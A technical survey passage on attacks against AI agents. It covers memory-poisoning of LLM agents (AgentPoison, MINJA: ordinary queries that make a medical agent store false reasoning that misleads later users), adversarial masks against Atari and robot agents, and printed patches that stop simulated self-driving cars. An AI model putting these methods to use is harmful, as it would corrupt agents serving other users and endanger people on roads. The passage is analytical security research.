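*AgentPoison* (2024) tested attacks on three such agents, including Agent-Driver, a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, and EHRAgent, which answers questions about medical records and normally starts with only four. Almost every attack on a memory that small succeeded, so the researchers added 700 more experiences to make the test harder.

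Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that AgentPoison's attacker must be able to place records directly in the agent's memory. The attacker also needs a way to get a particular trigger into a later request, because the records take effect when that trigger appears. Their own attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary requests and requires neither ability.

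In MINJA, an attacker might ask a medical agent about patient A and add a claim that A's data are now stored under patient B. The agent accepts the claim, looks up patient B and saves the exchange, so the victim stores the harmful data itself, as it does with a perturbed frame. The attacker repeats the request with less of the added text each time, until the memory contains a normal question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and may follow them.

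On average, in tests on three types of agent, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's requests produced the intended reasoning, and 76.8 per cent of victims' later requests went wrong in the way the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57 per cent for medical questions on the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9 per cent for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. The shopping agent saved only records of tasks completed to the user's satisfaction, but this offers little protection when the attacker is the user giving the feedback.

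These memories were small. EHRAgent again started with four records, the condition that had made the attacks in *AgentPoison* too easy. In the main medical and shopping tests, the attacker made 15 requests, each in several versions, alongside 50 ordinary ones. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at each number against victims on the hospital databases MIMIC-III and eICU and on the shopping site.

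| Ordinary requests | MIMIC-III | eICU | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Ordinary records more than halved the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III but made little difference elsewhere. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions about different patients look much alike, so harmless records crowd out the malicious ones. If so, the number of similar records matters more than the total, and a large memory might not protect an agent whose requests vary widely.

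MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common, and that an attacker facing separate memories could hijack the victim's account, which they consider easier than gaining system-level access. But hijacking an account is a considerable extra step, and needing it undercuts their claim that any user could carry out the attack.

Whether ordinary interaction could corrupt a driving agent's memory is an open question. Dong and colleagues give the example of a false record that makes a car stop suddenly on a freeway, but they tested only medical, shopping and question-answering agents. Agent-Driver's 23,000 experiences came from a published dataset, and an attacker would first need a way to get new ones stored.

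Dong and colleagues found MINJA's requests difficult to detect when they asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious ones. With instructions written for the attack on medical agents, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on MIMIC-III, but none of the 225 aimed at the shopping and question-answering agents. With more general instructions, it caught 82 of those 225, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on MIMIC-III.

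*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls the conditions behind MINJA's success rates idealised, and tests medical-record agents with different initial memories, numbers of attack prompts and retrieval settings. It also proposes two defences, one that scores how trustworthy the agent's inputs and outputs are, and one that filters the memory and gives older records less weight. The filter needs careful tuning, because a strict threshold can block every record and a loose one misses subtle attacks. Giving older records less weight may not help much against MINJA, because the attacker can act just before the victim does, as Dong and colleagues point out.

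An attacker may not need to talk to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines false information that reaches the agent's memory through tools such as web search. It criticises an earlier attack of this kind, Zombie Agents, because the agent has to store the same malicious text hundreds of times. A memory that discards duplicates would stop that attack.

Defences that work at a single stage leave gaps. The *MemPoison* benchmark (2026) found that checking records before the agent saves them mainly stops the most visible attacks. Such checks are less effective against records that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, or only when a trigger appears. Filtering the memory and using a second model as a judge reduced the overall damage but did not eliminate it.

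Agents could save and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving records more freely improves performance on long tasks, though it also gives attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, only partly cover attacks on memory.

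## Attacks prepared in advance

An attacker can escape most of the limits on a running system by doing the work before the attack begins. The simplest product of this work is a universal perturbation, a single mask that the attacker adds to every frame regardless of what is on the screen. In Tekgul and Marchal's tests, adding such a mask took less than 0.2 per cent of the time budget on Pong. The attacker searches for the mask on a copy of the victim's network, so the search needs no queries to the running agent and no pauses in the game. The attacker does not need write access to memory either, because the victim stores each perturbed frame itself. (Masks that differ by position in the stack are a partial exception.)

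An attacker with a universal mask does not need to see a frame before changing it. The mask could therefore work against a victim that leaves no spare time between frames, or on a signal that reaches the attacker and the victim at the same moment.

The linear explanation of FGSM also suggests why one mask can work on many frames. If the Q-values were weighted sums of the pixels, the weights would be the same for every frame, and FGSM would produce the same perturbation whenever the agent was choosing between the same actions. A real network's gradients vary from frame to frame, so a universal mask can exploit only what they have in common, which seems to be a good deal. In later Atari experiments, Ezgi Korkmaz found that the directions in which policies are most sensitive are correlated between states, and even between agents trained on different games.

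### Building a universal mask

Tekgul and Marchal adapted a method from image classification. Their attacker records every state the victim encounters in one game and copies the victim's weights into a private network. The attacker then discards the states where the choice of action makes little difference, and keeps a state $s$ only if

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a}\big[\operatorname{softmax}(Q(s,a))\big]\;\ge\;\beta$$

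where $\beta$ is the average of the left-hand side over the whole recording. The variance is high when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others. Lin and colleagues used a similar measure to decide when to strike. Here the attacker strikes at every frame, and the measure only determines which states the mask has to work on.

The mask $r$ starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the remaining states one by one. If adding $r$ to a state already changes the agent's action, the attacker moves on. Otherwise, the attacker finds the smallest extra change $\Delta r$ that would alter the action, adds it to $r$, and cuts back any value that exceeds ε. A change for one state can undo the effect on another, so the attacker repeats the pass until the mask changes the action in 95 per cent of the recorded states or the number of passes reaches a set maximum.

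The attacker finds $\Delta r$ with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the nearest point at which a network changes its decision. Suppose the agent currently prefers action $a$. For each alternative $b$, the attacker calculates the gap between the two Q-values and the direction that closes it fastest:

$$g_b = Q(s,a)-Q(s,b),\qquad w_b=\nabla_s Q(s,b)-\nabla_s Q(s,a)$$

If the Q-values changed linearly, the two actions would become equally attractive at a distance of $g_b/\lVert w_b\rVert_2$, and the shortest route there would be

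$$\Delta r=\frac{g_b}{\lVert w_b\rVert_2^2}\,w_b$$

With a gap of 0.2 and a gradient difference of length 0.5, for example, the distance is 0.4. A mask that changes all 28,224 input values by 0.01 has a length of 1.68, so a change of length 0.4 can stay within 0.01 per value if it is spread widely enough. DeepFool picks the alternative with the shortest distance and takes the step. Because the Q-values are not linear, it then recalculates everything from the new point and repeats until the action changes.

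This procedure takes far more computation than FGSM, because each step needs gradients for several actions and the attacker runs it on hundreds of states. It also pushes the agent toward whichever wrong action is easiest to produce, which may not be the most harmful one.

For agents that output action probabilities, the attacker copies the critic instead. Tekgul and Marchal say the attacker can then obtain Q-values by calculating the critic's value of the state for each action. But a critic usually gives only one value per state, so an attacker repeating the experiment would have to work out the missing step of getting a value for each action.

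### One mask for four frames

UAP-S has a separate mask for each position in the stack, and UAP-O has one mask for all four. To get the shared mask, the attacker splits the DeepFool direction $w$ into its four frames, $w_1$ to $w_4$, and replaces each with their average:

$$\Delta\tilde r_j=\frac{g}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\qquad\text{for every frame } j$$

Among all patterns that repeat across the four frames, the average is the one closest to the original direction.

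Averaging makes each step less effective unless the four frames have identical gradients. If the gradients are unrelated but equally strong, a step covers only a quarter of the distance to the point where the action changes, and if they cancel out, it covers none. DeepFool therefore needs more steps, which is probably one reason UAP-O took three to five times as long to compute as UAP-S.

Because a shared mask shifts all frames equally, it also cannot affect the differences between them, from which the agent can tell which way the ball is moving. UAP-O still made the DQN lose heavily at Pong, so an attacker apparently does not need to falsify the ball's motion.

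The third attack, OSFW(U), does not use DeepFool. It averages gradients as OSFW does, but the attacker averages them once, on a recording, and can reuse the result in every later game.

### Results on Atari games

Tekgul and Marchal tested the attacks on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, against agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. Each result is an average over ten games. UAP-S cut the return by more than half for all nine agents once ε reached 0.004, or about one brightness level. UAP-O needed about 0.006 to be effective. At ε = 0.01, every attack eliminated nearly all of the return, except against the PPO agent on Freeway. FGSM was the most effective attack overall, as expected, since it fits each perturbation to its state and can rewrite stored frames.

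The preparation is cheap. The table shows the computing time for Pong, not counting the time to record the game.

| Victim | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 36 s | 138 s | 5.3 s |
| PPO | 42 s | 138 s | 7.0 s |
| A2C | 11 s | 56 s | 7.2 s |

The UAP-O figures for DQN and PPO are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. Either way, none of the masks took more than a few minutes to prepare.

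OSFW(U) was the quickest method, and with ε = 0.01 it did as much damage to the DQN as UAP-S on Pong and slightly more on Freeway, where it reduced the score to 0.5. UAP-S makes a fainter mask, because DeepFool searches for small changes and leaves many pixels well below the limit, while OSFW(U) changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. Tekgul and Marchal conclude that UAP-S and UAP-O are likely to be harder to spot.

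Ten games per agent is a small sample, but the effects are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. A bigger limitation is that an Atari game looks almost the same each time it is played, with the same background and the same few moving objects, so the game under attack closely resembles the one the attacker recorded.

### How much larger a fixed mask has to be

A fixed mask needs to be larger than a perturbation made for each frame. In the first version of the CopyCAT paper, *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) attacked DQN and Rainbow agents on Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO, changing only the newest frame. As in their workshop paper, perturbations computed for each frame generally reduced the agents to random play at an ε of 0.2 brightness levels. A fixed mask, made by averaging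 gradients over a recorded game, needed about 1.5 levels, or 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To save this computation, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation about seven times as large. The larger perturbation is still too faint for a person to notice, but it changes brightness by one or two levels, so it can survive rounding.

Only the overall size of these fixed masks was limited, so they could change some pixels by much more than 1.5 levels. When Hussenot and colleagues limited every pixel separately, the fixed mask was ineffective against the Rainbow agent on Space Invaders, even at ε = 3. That is slightly more than the 0.01 at which OSFW(U), which is calculated very similarly and has the same kind of limit, ruined the agents' performance in Tekgul and Marchal's experiments. OSFW(U) has masks for all four frames, while the earlier attack has one for the newest frame only, which may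 explain part of the difference. The two papers also used different games and, in this case, different types of agent.

### Robots and photographs

Tekgul and Marchal also attacked two PPO agents that control simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Humanoid. The agents' inputs are measurements such as joint angles and speeds, and their actions are continuous, so there is no list of Q-values to reorder. Instead, the attacker searches for a mask that lowers the critic's estimate of the state's value by at least a set amount.

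The masks took 9 seconds to compute for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid, and the attacks needed an ε of about 0.2 to fool the agents effectively. That value is not comparable with the 0.01 on Pong, because the inputs in Walker2d and Humanoid are not pixels. The universal mask did more damage than FGSM on Walker2d at ε = 0.12 and above, but FGSM was more effective on Humanoid.

The attacks probably needed a large ε because they targeted the critic, which does not choose the actions. An attacker can lower the critic's value estimates without changing what the robot does. Tekgul and Marchal suggest attacking a copy of the policy itself, but leave that for later work. A fixed mask on such a robot adds a constant error to each sensor reading, as bad calibration would, so an attacker might be able to produce one by tampering with the sensors instead of the data.

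To test the methods on more varied inputs, Tekgul and Marchal tried OSFW(U) on VGG-16, an image classifier, with photographs from the ImageNet collection. The attack changed the classification of at most 30 per cent of the images, with ε at about 4 per cent of the brightness range. They compare this with 78 per cent for UAP-S, a figure they take from the original paper on universal perturbations.

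Hussenot and colleagues ran a similar test with CopyCAT's method on the same type of classifier. They computed a mask from only 80 photographs, and it made the network label 88 per cent of the other 920 as tiger sharks. Forcing a particular label is harder than causing any error, but they do not state how large the mask was.

These results suggest that a single averaged gradient is enough when all the inputs look alike, as in Pong, but that varied scenes require a mask optimised over many steps. The extra computation hardly matters, because the attacker does it before the attack. Working in many different rooms would therefore not make a robot any safer from an attacker with a few more hours to prepare.

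### Steering the victim with CopyCAT

A single mask can make an agent fail, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the agent does instead. CopyCAT uses one mask for each action. When the attacker wants the agent to move left, they add the mask for "left" to the frame, whatever it shows. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker needs at most 18 masks.

The attacker first records observations while the victim plays normally. For each action $a$, the attacker then looks for the mask $\delta_a$ that maximises

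$$\mathbb{E}_{o_t\in D}\Big[\log \pi\big(a\mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\;o_{1:t-1})\big)-\alpha\lVert\delta_a\rVert_2\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

where $D$ is the recording and $f$ builds the state from the newest frame $o_t$ and the earlier ones. The first term rewards masks that make the victim likely to choose $a$, on average over the recording. The second favours fainter masks, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. (The formula in the 2020 paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour larger masks. The 2019 version has the term the right way round.)

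Hussenot and colleagues used 10,000 recorded observations, which an agent making 15 decisions per second produces in about 11 minutes. They optimised each mask with Adam in batches of eight observations.

During the attack, the attacker runs a second policy, the target policy, on the clean frames and adds the mask for whichever action that policy picks. This takes one forward pass per decision, which fits easily into the time budget on Pong if the target policy is about the size of the DQN. The attack leaves the victim's network and weights unchanged, but the target policy in effect chooses the victim's actions.

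The experiments used Rainbow, a better player than the victim, as the target policy, so that a rise in the victim's score would show that the attacker had control and wasn't just causing confusion. CopyCAT controlled nearly every action, and the victim's score consistently reached the target's with ε at 0.04 or above and a small enough $\alpha$. An ε of 0.04 is about ten brightness levels, four times the value that UAP-S needed to make agents lose. A real attacker would presumably choose a more harmful target policy and would have to write it by hand or train it, and training normally requires a copy of the environment.

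The masks have to work in conditions that the recording does not contain. Under attack, the three stored frames carry masks for earlier actions, while the recorded ones are clean. The victim also visits parts of the game that it would not normally reach. In the 2019 version, Hussenot and colleagues prepared for both problems by adding random noise of up to 50 brightness levels to the older frames during the optimisation and including 25 games played by the target policy alongside 25 played by the victim. With those masks, the victim matched over 95 per cent of the target's actions, but some pixels changed by as much as 75 levels. The 2020 version drops both precautions from the method and does better with far fainter masks, so the problems seem to be minor on these games.

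### CopyCAT without the weights

Hussenot and colleagues also tried CopyCAT without access to the victim's weights. They assumed the attacker can query the victim before the attack and has several surrogates trained with the same algorithm as the victim (four in the experiment).

Masks made for one surrogate might not work on the victim, so the attacker makes each mask work on random mixtures of the four surrogates' predictions, in the hope that the victim behaves like one of the mixtures. The attacker produces 100 candidate masks for each action and queries the victim to choose among them. Each query is a stack of four consecutive recorded frames, with random masks on the first three and the candidate on the last. The attacker keeps the candidate that most often makes the victim choose the intended action.

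Such queries are much easier to make than those for a finite-difference gradient, because they only need to reveal which action the victim picks and can take as long as the attacker likes. The attacker still has to feed the victim frames of their own choosing, so in practice they would need a copy of the victim they can test in private.

On Air Raid, the only game reported, the black-box attack worked less well than the version that used the victim's weights. Hussenot and colleagues call the results preliminary. They expect targeted masks to transfer poorly between agents, because two agents trained with the same algorithm can choose actions in very different ways. They suggest training the surrogates to imitate the victim.

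### Networks that produce the perturbation

A fixed mask does not adapt to what is happening in the game. An attacker can instead train a network that takes each state as input and produces a suitable perturbation in one forward pass. SEBA's generator works this way, and Xiao and colleagues had earlier proposed a version called N-attack for attackers who know the victim's weights.

N-attack's network $h$ takes the state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $h(s;w)$, where $w$ are the network's own weights. Its last operation is $\epsilon\tanh(\cdot)$, which keeps every value between −ε and ε. To train it against a DQN, the attacker lets the victim play on perturbed states and adjusts $w$ to reduce

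$$\Big(Q\big(s+h(s;w),a\big)-\big[-r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q\big(s'+h(s';w),a'\big)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $r$ is the victim's reward and $s'$ is the next state. This is the standard formula for training a DQN, with two changes. The reward has the opposite sign, and the attacker adjusts the perturbation while leaving $Q$ alone. If the training succeeds, the victim's Q-values on perturbed states predict how badly each action will turn out. The victim still picks the action with the highest value, which is now the worst one.

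On the driving simulator TORCS, N-attack did more damage than FGSM and caused many more collisions. FGSM only discourages the action the victim prefers at that moment, while N-attack learns from what happens after the victim acts. Xiao and colleagues do not say how long the training took. As published, the attack perturbs the whole state, so it needs write access to the stored frames. An attacker could avoid needing that access by training the network to change only the newest frame.

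Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe how hard it is to learn a perturbation by trial and error alone. They tested SA-RL, an earlier attack that treats the victim and the game as one environment and learns from the victim's lost reward, without using the victim's gradients. For an Atari agent, it must learn to set 28,224 values at every step. After as much training as the attack it was compared with, it had reduced a DQN's Pong score only from 21 to 20. It did much better on simulated robots with between 11 and 111 inputs, and on one of them, HalfCheetah, it was the strongest attack tested.

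The PA-AD attack makes the learning problem smaller by splitting it in two. A network called the director chooses which action the victim should take, and the attacker then uses FGSM to find a perturbation that produces that action. On Pong, the director chooses among a handful of actions and doesn't have to choose a change for each pixel. If the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses how to shift the probabilities. The director is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the victim's.

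The results are striking. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games for four of the DQN agents.

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,304 |

The perturbation on Pong is a fiftieth of the size Tekgul and Marchal used. It is also about a twentieth of one brightness level, so these results are better evidence of how fragile the networks are than of what an attacker could do to a running system. The comparison with FGSM is still useful because both attacks compute their perturbations in the same way. PA-AD does more damage because its director plans ahead and can lead the victim into a bad position several steps later.

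PA-AD is only partly prepared in advance. The director is trained beforehand, but the attacker still has to back-propagate through the victim at every decision. On Pong, this would take roughly 1.7 milliseconds, including the director's forward pass, which is well within the time available. On a robot with a large policy, it could be too slow for the same reasons as FGSM. The published version also perturbs all four frames in the stack.

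### What the preparation involves

The attacks differ widely in how much they ask of the attacker beforehand.

| Attack | Preparation | Work at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| OSFW(U) | One recorded game and a few seconds of computing | Add the mask |
| UAP-S, UAP-O | One recorded game and up to a few minutes of computing | Add a mask |
| CopyCAT | 10,000 recorded observations and a target policy | One forward pass, then add a mask |
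| N-attack | Reinforcement learning against the victim | One forward pass |
| PA-AD | Reinforcement learning against the victim | One forward pass and one FGSM step |

The learned attacks are much more demanding because the attacker's network must be trained on how the victim and the game respond to its perturbations, which a recording can't show. Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD for 5 million frames against each DQN agent and 10 million against each A2C agent. At 60 frames per second, that is about 23 and 46 hours of continuous play. Training against a deployed agent would mean openly sabotaging it for a day or two, so an attacker would realistically train in a replica of the environment, with a copy of the victim.

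Training times for a single run can also understate the computation an attack requires. On the simulated robot Walker, training one PA-AD attacker took about an hour and a half on a graphics card, but Sun and colleagues trained 50 with different settings, for a total of about 73 hours, and reported the strongest. SA-RL is more sensitive to its settings than PA-AD. Of 216 combinations tried on Walker, only one brought the robot's reward down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it almost unchanged. About a fifth of PA-AD's combinations got the reward below 2,000.

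This effort may be worthwhile for an attacker who wants strong results from small changes. On Walker, PA-AD reduced the reward from 4,472 to 804 with ε = 0.05, a quarter of the ε that Tekgul and Marchal's universal mask needed on the same task. But PA-AD also used the policy itself and fitted its perturbation to each state, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the training alone.

All these attacks also depend on the victim staying the same. The attacker computes each mask for one set of weights, so retraining the agent may make the mask useless. Recomputing a Pong mask takes about a minute, but the attacker first has to steal the new weights or build new surrogates. Tekgul and Marchal leave attacks without access to the weights to future work, in which they plan to extract a copy of the model and look for masks that transfer.

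### Where the mask goes in

The attacker still needs somewhere to insert the change. Tekgul and Marchal add their masks to the processed frames, which requires access to the agent's image-processing software. This is a strong requirement, given that their paper rules out tampering with the agent's memory.

Hussenot and colleagues describe CopyCAT as an attack on raw observations, but their numbers indicate that it also alters frames after they have been reduced to 84×84 pixels. They report that FGSM with ε = 0.03 produces a perturbation of length 2.52, which is 0.03 × 84, exactly the length for an image of that size. The console's own colour frames would give a much larger figure. Here, "raw" means that the attack changes one new frame and not the stack.

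An attacker who can reach only the colour frames might still be able to use these masks. The grey value of a pixel is a weighted average of its red, green and blue values, so adding the same amount to all three adds that amount to the grey value. Shrinking the frame mostly averages neighbouring pixels. The attacker could therefore enlarge the 84×84 mask to 210×160 and add it to the colour image, and converting the image to grey and shrinking it would recover something close to the original mask. Fine detail would blur because the frame shrinks by a factor of 2.5 vertically and 1.9 horizontally, so the pixels do not line up. Rounding would also turn a change of 2.55 brightness levels into 2 or 3. It would be better to include the conversion when optimising the mask, which adds no computation at run time. Neither group tested this, so the loss in effectiveness is unknown.

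### Patches for robots

An attacker who can put the change into the scene itself doesn't have to insert it into the robot's image data. A patch can work for this because it covers a small area but may change the colours there as much as the attacker likes. If a printed patch is left on a table, the robot's own camera captures it, and the attacker needs no access to the robot's software. A faint mask over the whole image doesn't work, because no one can shift every pixel of a robot's view by a set amount from outside.

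Many vision-language-action models leave no time for even one gradient step between calls, so this kind of preparation is more attractive against them than against Atari agents. A finished patch needs no computation during the attack, so a slow model such as VLA-0 is no better protected than a fast one. The patch that Zhang and colleagues compared with their own attack took about 15 hours to make, but the attacker makes it only once, before the attack.

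Unlike a digital mask, which always covers the same pixels, a physical patch appears larger or smaller as the camera moves, changes colour with the lighting, and may be hidden by the robot's arm or the object it is holding. The attacker can prepare for this by optimising the patch over many positions and lighting conditions, which requires more offline computation. People can also see the patch, though they may have no reason to suspect that a colourful sticker on a workbench is an attack.

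## What the limits mean for autonomous driving

Hussenot et al. and Tekgul and Marchal use the self-driving car to explain why attacks on running agents matter, but they tested their attacks on games, simulated walking robots and photographs. A car is harder to attack in some ways, since traffic does not pause and the network that processes the camera images is one part of a larger system with its own checks. But a car is also more exposed, because it drives through public places where anyone can put up a sign or lay something on the road.

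### Reinforcement learning in driving

Some early driving agents learned by trial and error on the road. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the example of a real car that learned to follow a lane with a single camera and a reward based on distance. In much of the recent research, developers first train a network to imitate recorded driving and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

A popular method for the second stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The network proposes several paths for the same scene, a set of rules or another model scores them, and training makes the paths with above-average scores more likely. *DriveFine* (2026) uses GRPO with rule-based scores. In *VeriFine* (2026), a judge model provides the reward for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 8 billion parameters, and helps pick 25,000 training examples from 400,000.

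Letting a car learn from its mistakes on real roads would be dangerous, so the method in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) collects situations in which an expert had to take over from the driving model, reconstructs them, and lets the model practise on the reconstructions. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for driving as still at an early stage, because training is often unstable and depends on rewards that developers must design specifically for driving.

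These are all research models, so they don't show whether commercial cars run policies trained by reinforcement learning, or how many images and decisions such cars handle per second. Tekgul and Marchal's time limit of 16.3 milliseconds on Pong therefore doesn't indicate how long someone attacking a car would have. A car that made ten decisions per second would have 100 milliseconds for each, but a large driving model could need most of that time to run.

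Some attacks depend on how the agent was trained. Against PPO and A2C agents, Tekgul and Marchal compute their masks on a copy of the critic. GRPO compares the proposed paths with one another and needs no critic, so an attacker would have to target the path itself. A path is also harder to change usefully than a move in Pong, where a tiny shift in the Q-values can swap "up" for "down". Shifting a planned path slightly may move the car by only a few centimetres.

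### The four demands in traffic

An attacker cannot pause traffic while computing an attack. In Ali and colleagues' tests, the longest Carlini-Wagner run took 963 milliseconds on a single Pong frame. A car moving at 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour) travels more than 12 metres in that time, so its camera captures a different scene by the time the computation ends.

Querying the whole car is even slower, because someone has to drive it past a changed object to see how it reacts. A full finite-difference estimate for one 84×84 frame needs 14,112 queries, which would take almost ten days at one drive per minute. An attacker would realistically need a private copy of the network instead.

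A car can also use information from sources other than its camera. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined nine open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a yearly competition for driving agents in the CARLA simulator. All nine use cameras, but seven also compare the car's position with GPS targets along the route, and three use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Six of the nine predict waypoints, a series of points for the car to drive through. A separate controller turns these into steering and throttle commands, whereas in Pong the network's chosen move goes directly to the game.

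A car's memory is also different. A driving system may keep a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and update it with each new image, rather than stack the last four images. An attacker outside the car can change this list only by showing the sensors something misleading. The attacker also cannot easily predict how long the false entry will last, because its removal depends on the tracking software, whereas a frame in the Atari stack disappears after four decisions.

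### Stopping and steering cars in CARLA

Many attacks on driving systems have targeted a single network, such as one that detects lanes or signs. Wong and colleagues tested whether fooling a network is enough to make a whole driving agent misbehave. They attacked three of the nine Leaderboard agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without changing the agents' code. All three rely on cameras to see the road and have no lidar. As far as the researchers know, no real vehicle uses these agents.

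The attacker in this study knows the weights of the camera network, perhaps because the developers published them, but has no access to the GPS readings, the controller or the agent's rules. The attacker can put a printed patch on the road, a sign or a building, but cannot change it afterwards. The patch does not have to look harmless, because Wong and colleagues assume no human is involved in the driving.

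The patches had one of two goals, to stop the car or to make it leave its lane. For a network that predicts waypoints, the stopping patch minimises

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert (x_i,y_i)\rVert^2$$

where $(x_i,y_i)$ is the position of the $i$-th waypoint relative to the car. Reducing $A$ pulls the whole path back towards the car, until the path leads nowhere. For a network that controls the pedals directly, the patch maximises braking. The steering patches instead push the predicted speed and direction towards values that the attacker has chosen.

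Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the chosen location, five times on a straight road and eight times at a turn, and recorded its camera footage. They optimised each patch on these recordings, allowing for its apparent size, angle and colour. The attacker doesn't query the car or compute anything during the attack.

A single patch of 4 square metres on the straight road stopped all three agents. It stopped TCP in all three test runs. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without correcting for colour and light.

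Steering the cars was much harder. Wong and colleagues designed patches to send the cars into the oncoming lane on the straight road and straight ahead at a right turn. The patches changed the waypoints roughly as intended, but the cars stayed on course.

TCP and NEAT both have a GPS rule that can overrule the network. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target. Both agents also pass the waypoints through a PID controller, a standard component whose usual formula is

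$$u_t=K_p\,e_t+K_i\sum_{j\le t}e_j+K_d\,(e_t-e_{t-1})$$

Here $u_t$ is the steering command and $e_t$ is the angle between the direction of the waypoints and the car's heading. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the steering responds to the current angle, to angles that have persisted over time, and to sudden changes. Depending on these constants, a weak or brief false signal may hardly affect the steering.

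The researchers then switched off the GPS rules to see which safeguard had protected each car.

| Agent | Network's output | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, GPS rule off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Waypoints and direct commands | Car stops | Car stays on course | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Waypoints | Car stops | Car stays on course | Car stays on course |
| Rails | Direct commands | Car stops | No result given | No result given |

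Wong and colleagues attribute NEAT's last result to its PID controller. They also replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn, which gives the attacker more control than any patch could. TCP and NEAT then left their lanes only when the GPS rules were off. NEAT's controller therefore stops a weak false signal but not a strong one, and a more effective patch might get past it.

This test is better evidence for the GPS rule than the failed patches are, because it doesn't depend on how good the patches were. According to Wong and colleagues, the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town. Elsewhere, the car may have to rely on its other safeguards. However, earlier research found that GPS rules can cause driving errors when nobody is attacking.

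The rule did not prevent the stopping attacks, probably because it checks the direction of the waypoints, and a car that stops in its lane is still pointing the right way. A sudden stop in fast traffic can cause a collision from behind.

The missing steering results for Rails would have been especially informative because Rails appears to lack both safeguards that protected the other two agents. It uses no GPS targets, and its network outputs steering commands directly. The tests also cover only two locations in one town, and the agents date from 2021 and 2022. The results are therefore better evidence that the rest of a driving system can block an attack than of how often it would do so in a 2026 car.

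### Printed patches and altered signs

A printed patch or an altered sign is an attack prepared in advance, like the patches for robots, so it makes none of the four demands on the attacker while the car drives. What limits the attacker instead is how the patch looks from the car. A patch lying flat on the road appears narrower in proportion to its distance $d$. Its apparent height shrinks even faster, roughly in proportion to $d^2$, because the camera also views it at a shallower angle. The number of pixels it covers is therefore roughly proportional to

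$$\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{d^2}=\frac{1}{d^3}$$

A patch lying flat on the road covers about an eighth as many pixels from 40 metres away as from 20 metres, while an upright sign covers a quarter as many. A car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 20 metres in about a second and a half, so a patch that works only at close range has little time to affect the driving.

Lighting is another difficulty. CARLA's simulated daylight washed out the patches' colours, so Wong and colleagues turned off the lighting effects on them. Each patch then appeared in almost exactly the colours they had chosen. They varied the colours and brightness slightly while optimising, so the patches can tolerate some change, but the study does not establish that a printed patch would stop a car in real sun and shadow. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes physical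 attacks in general as costly to deploy, sensitive to conditions and often hard to use in more than one setting.

Commercial traffic-sign recognition gives a better idea of how such attacks perform outside a simulator. It is usually a separate component rather than a reinforcement-learning agent, but it faces the same kind of printed attack. Researchers have tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems, trying either to hide a real sign or to make the system detect a false one. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not transfer reliably to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

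The researchers suggest that one major reason may be that commercial systems commonly store the signs they detect, because a speed limit still applies after the sign has left the camera's view. This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. If a single reading is enough to store a sign, an attacker hiding a real sign has to fool the system in every frame until the car has passed, while an attacker faking one has to succeed only once.

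A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the sign is in view for $n$ frames and the attack works in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{invent}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 20 frames were independent, an attack that hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames would succeed overall only 36 per cent of the time, while an attack that makes a false sign appear in just 5 per cent of frames would succeed 64 per cent of the time. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works at one distance will often work a metre closer. A system may also wait for several matching readings before it stores a sign. Both would weaken the effect, but a test on single images could still overrate attacks that hide signs and underrate those that create false ones.

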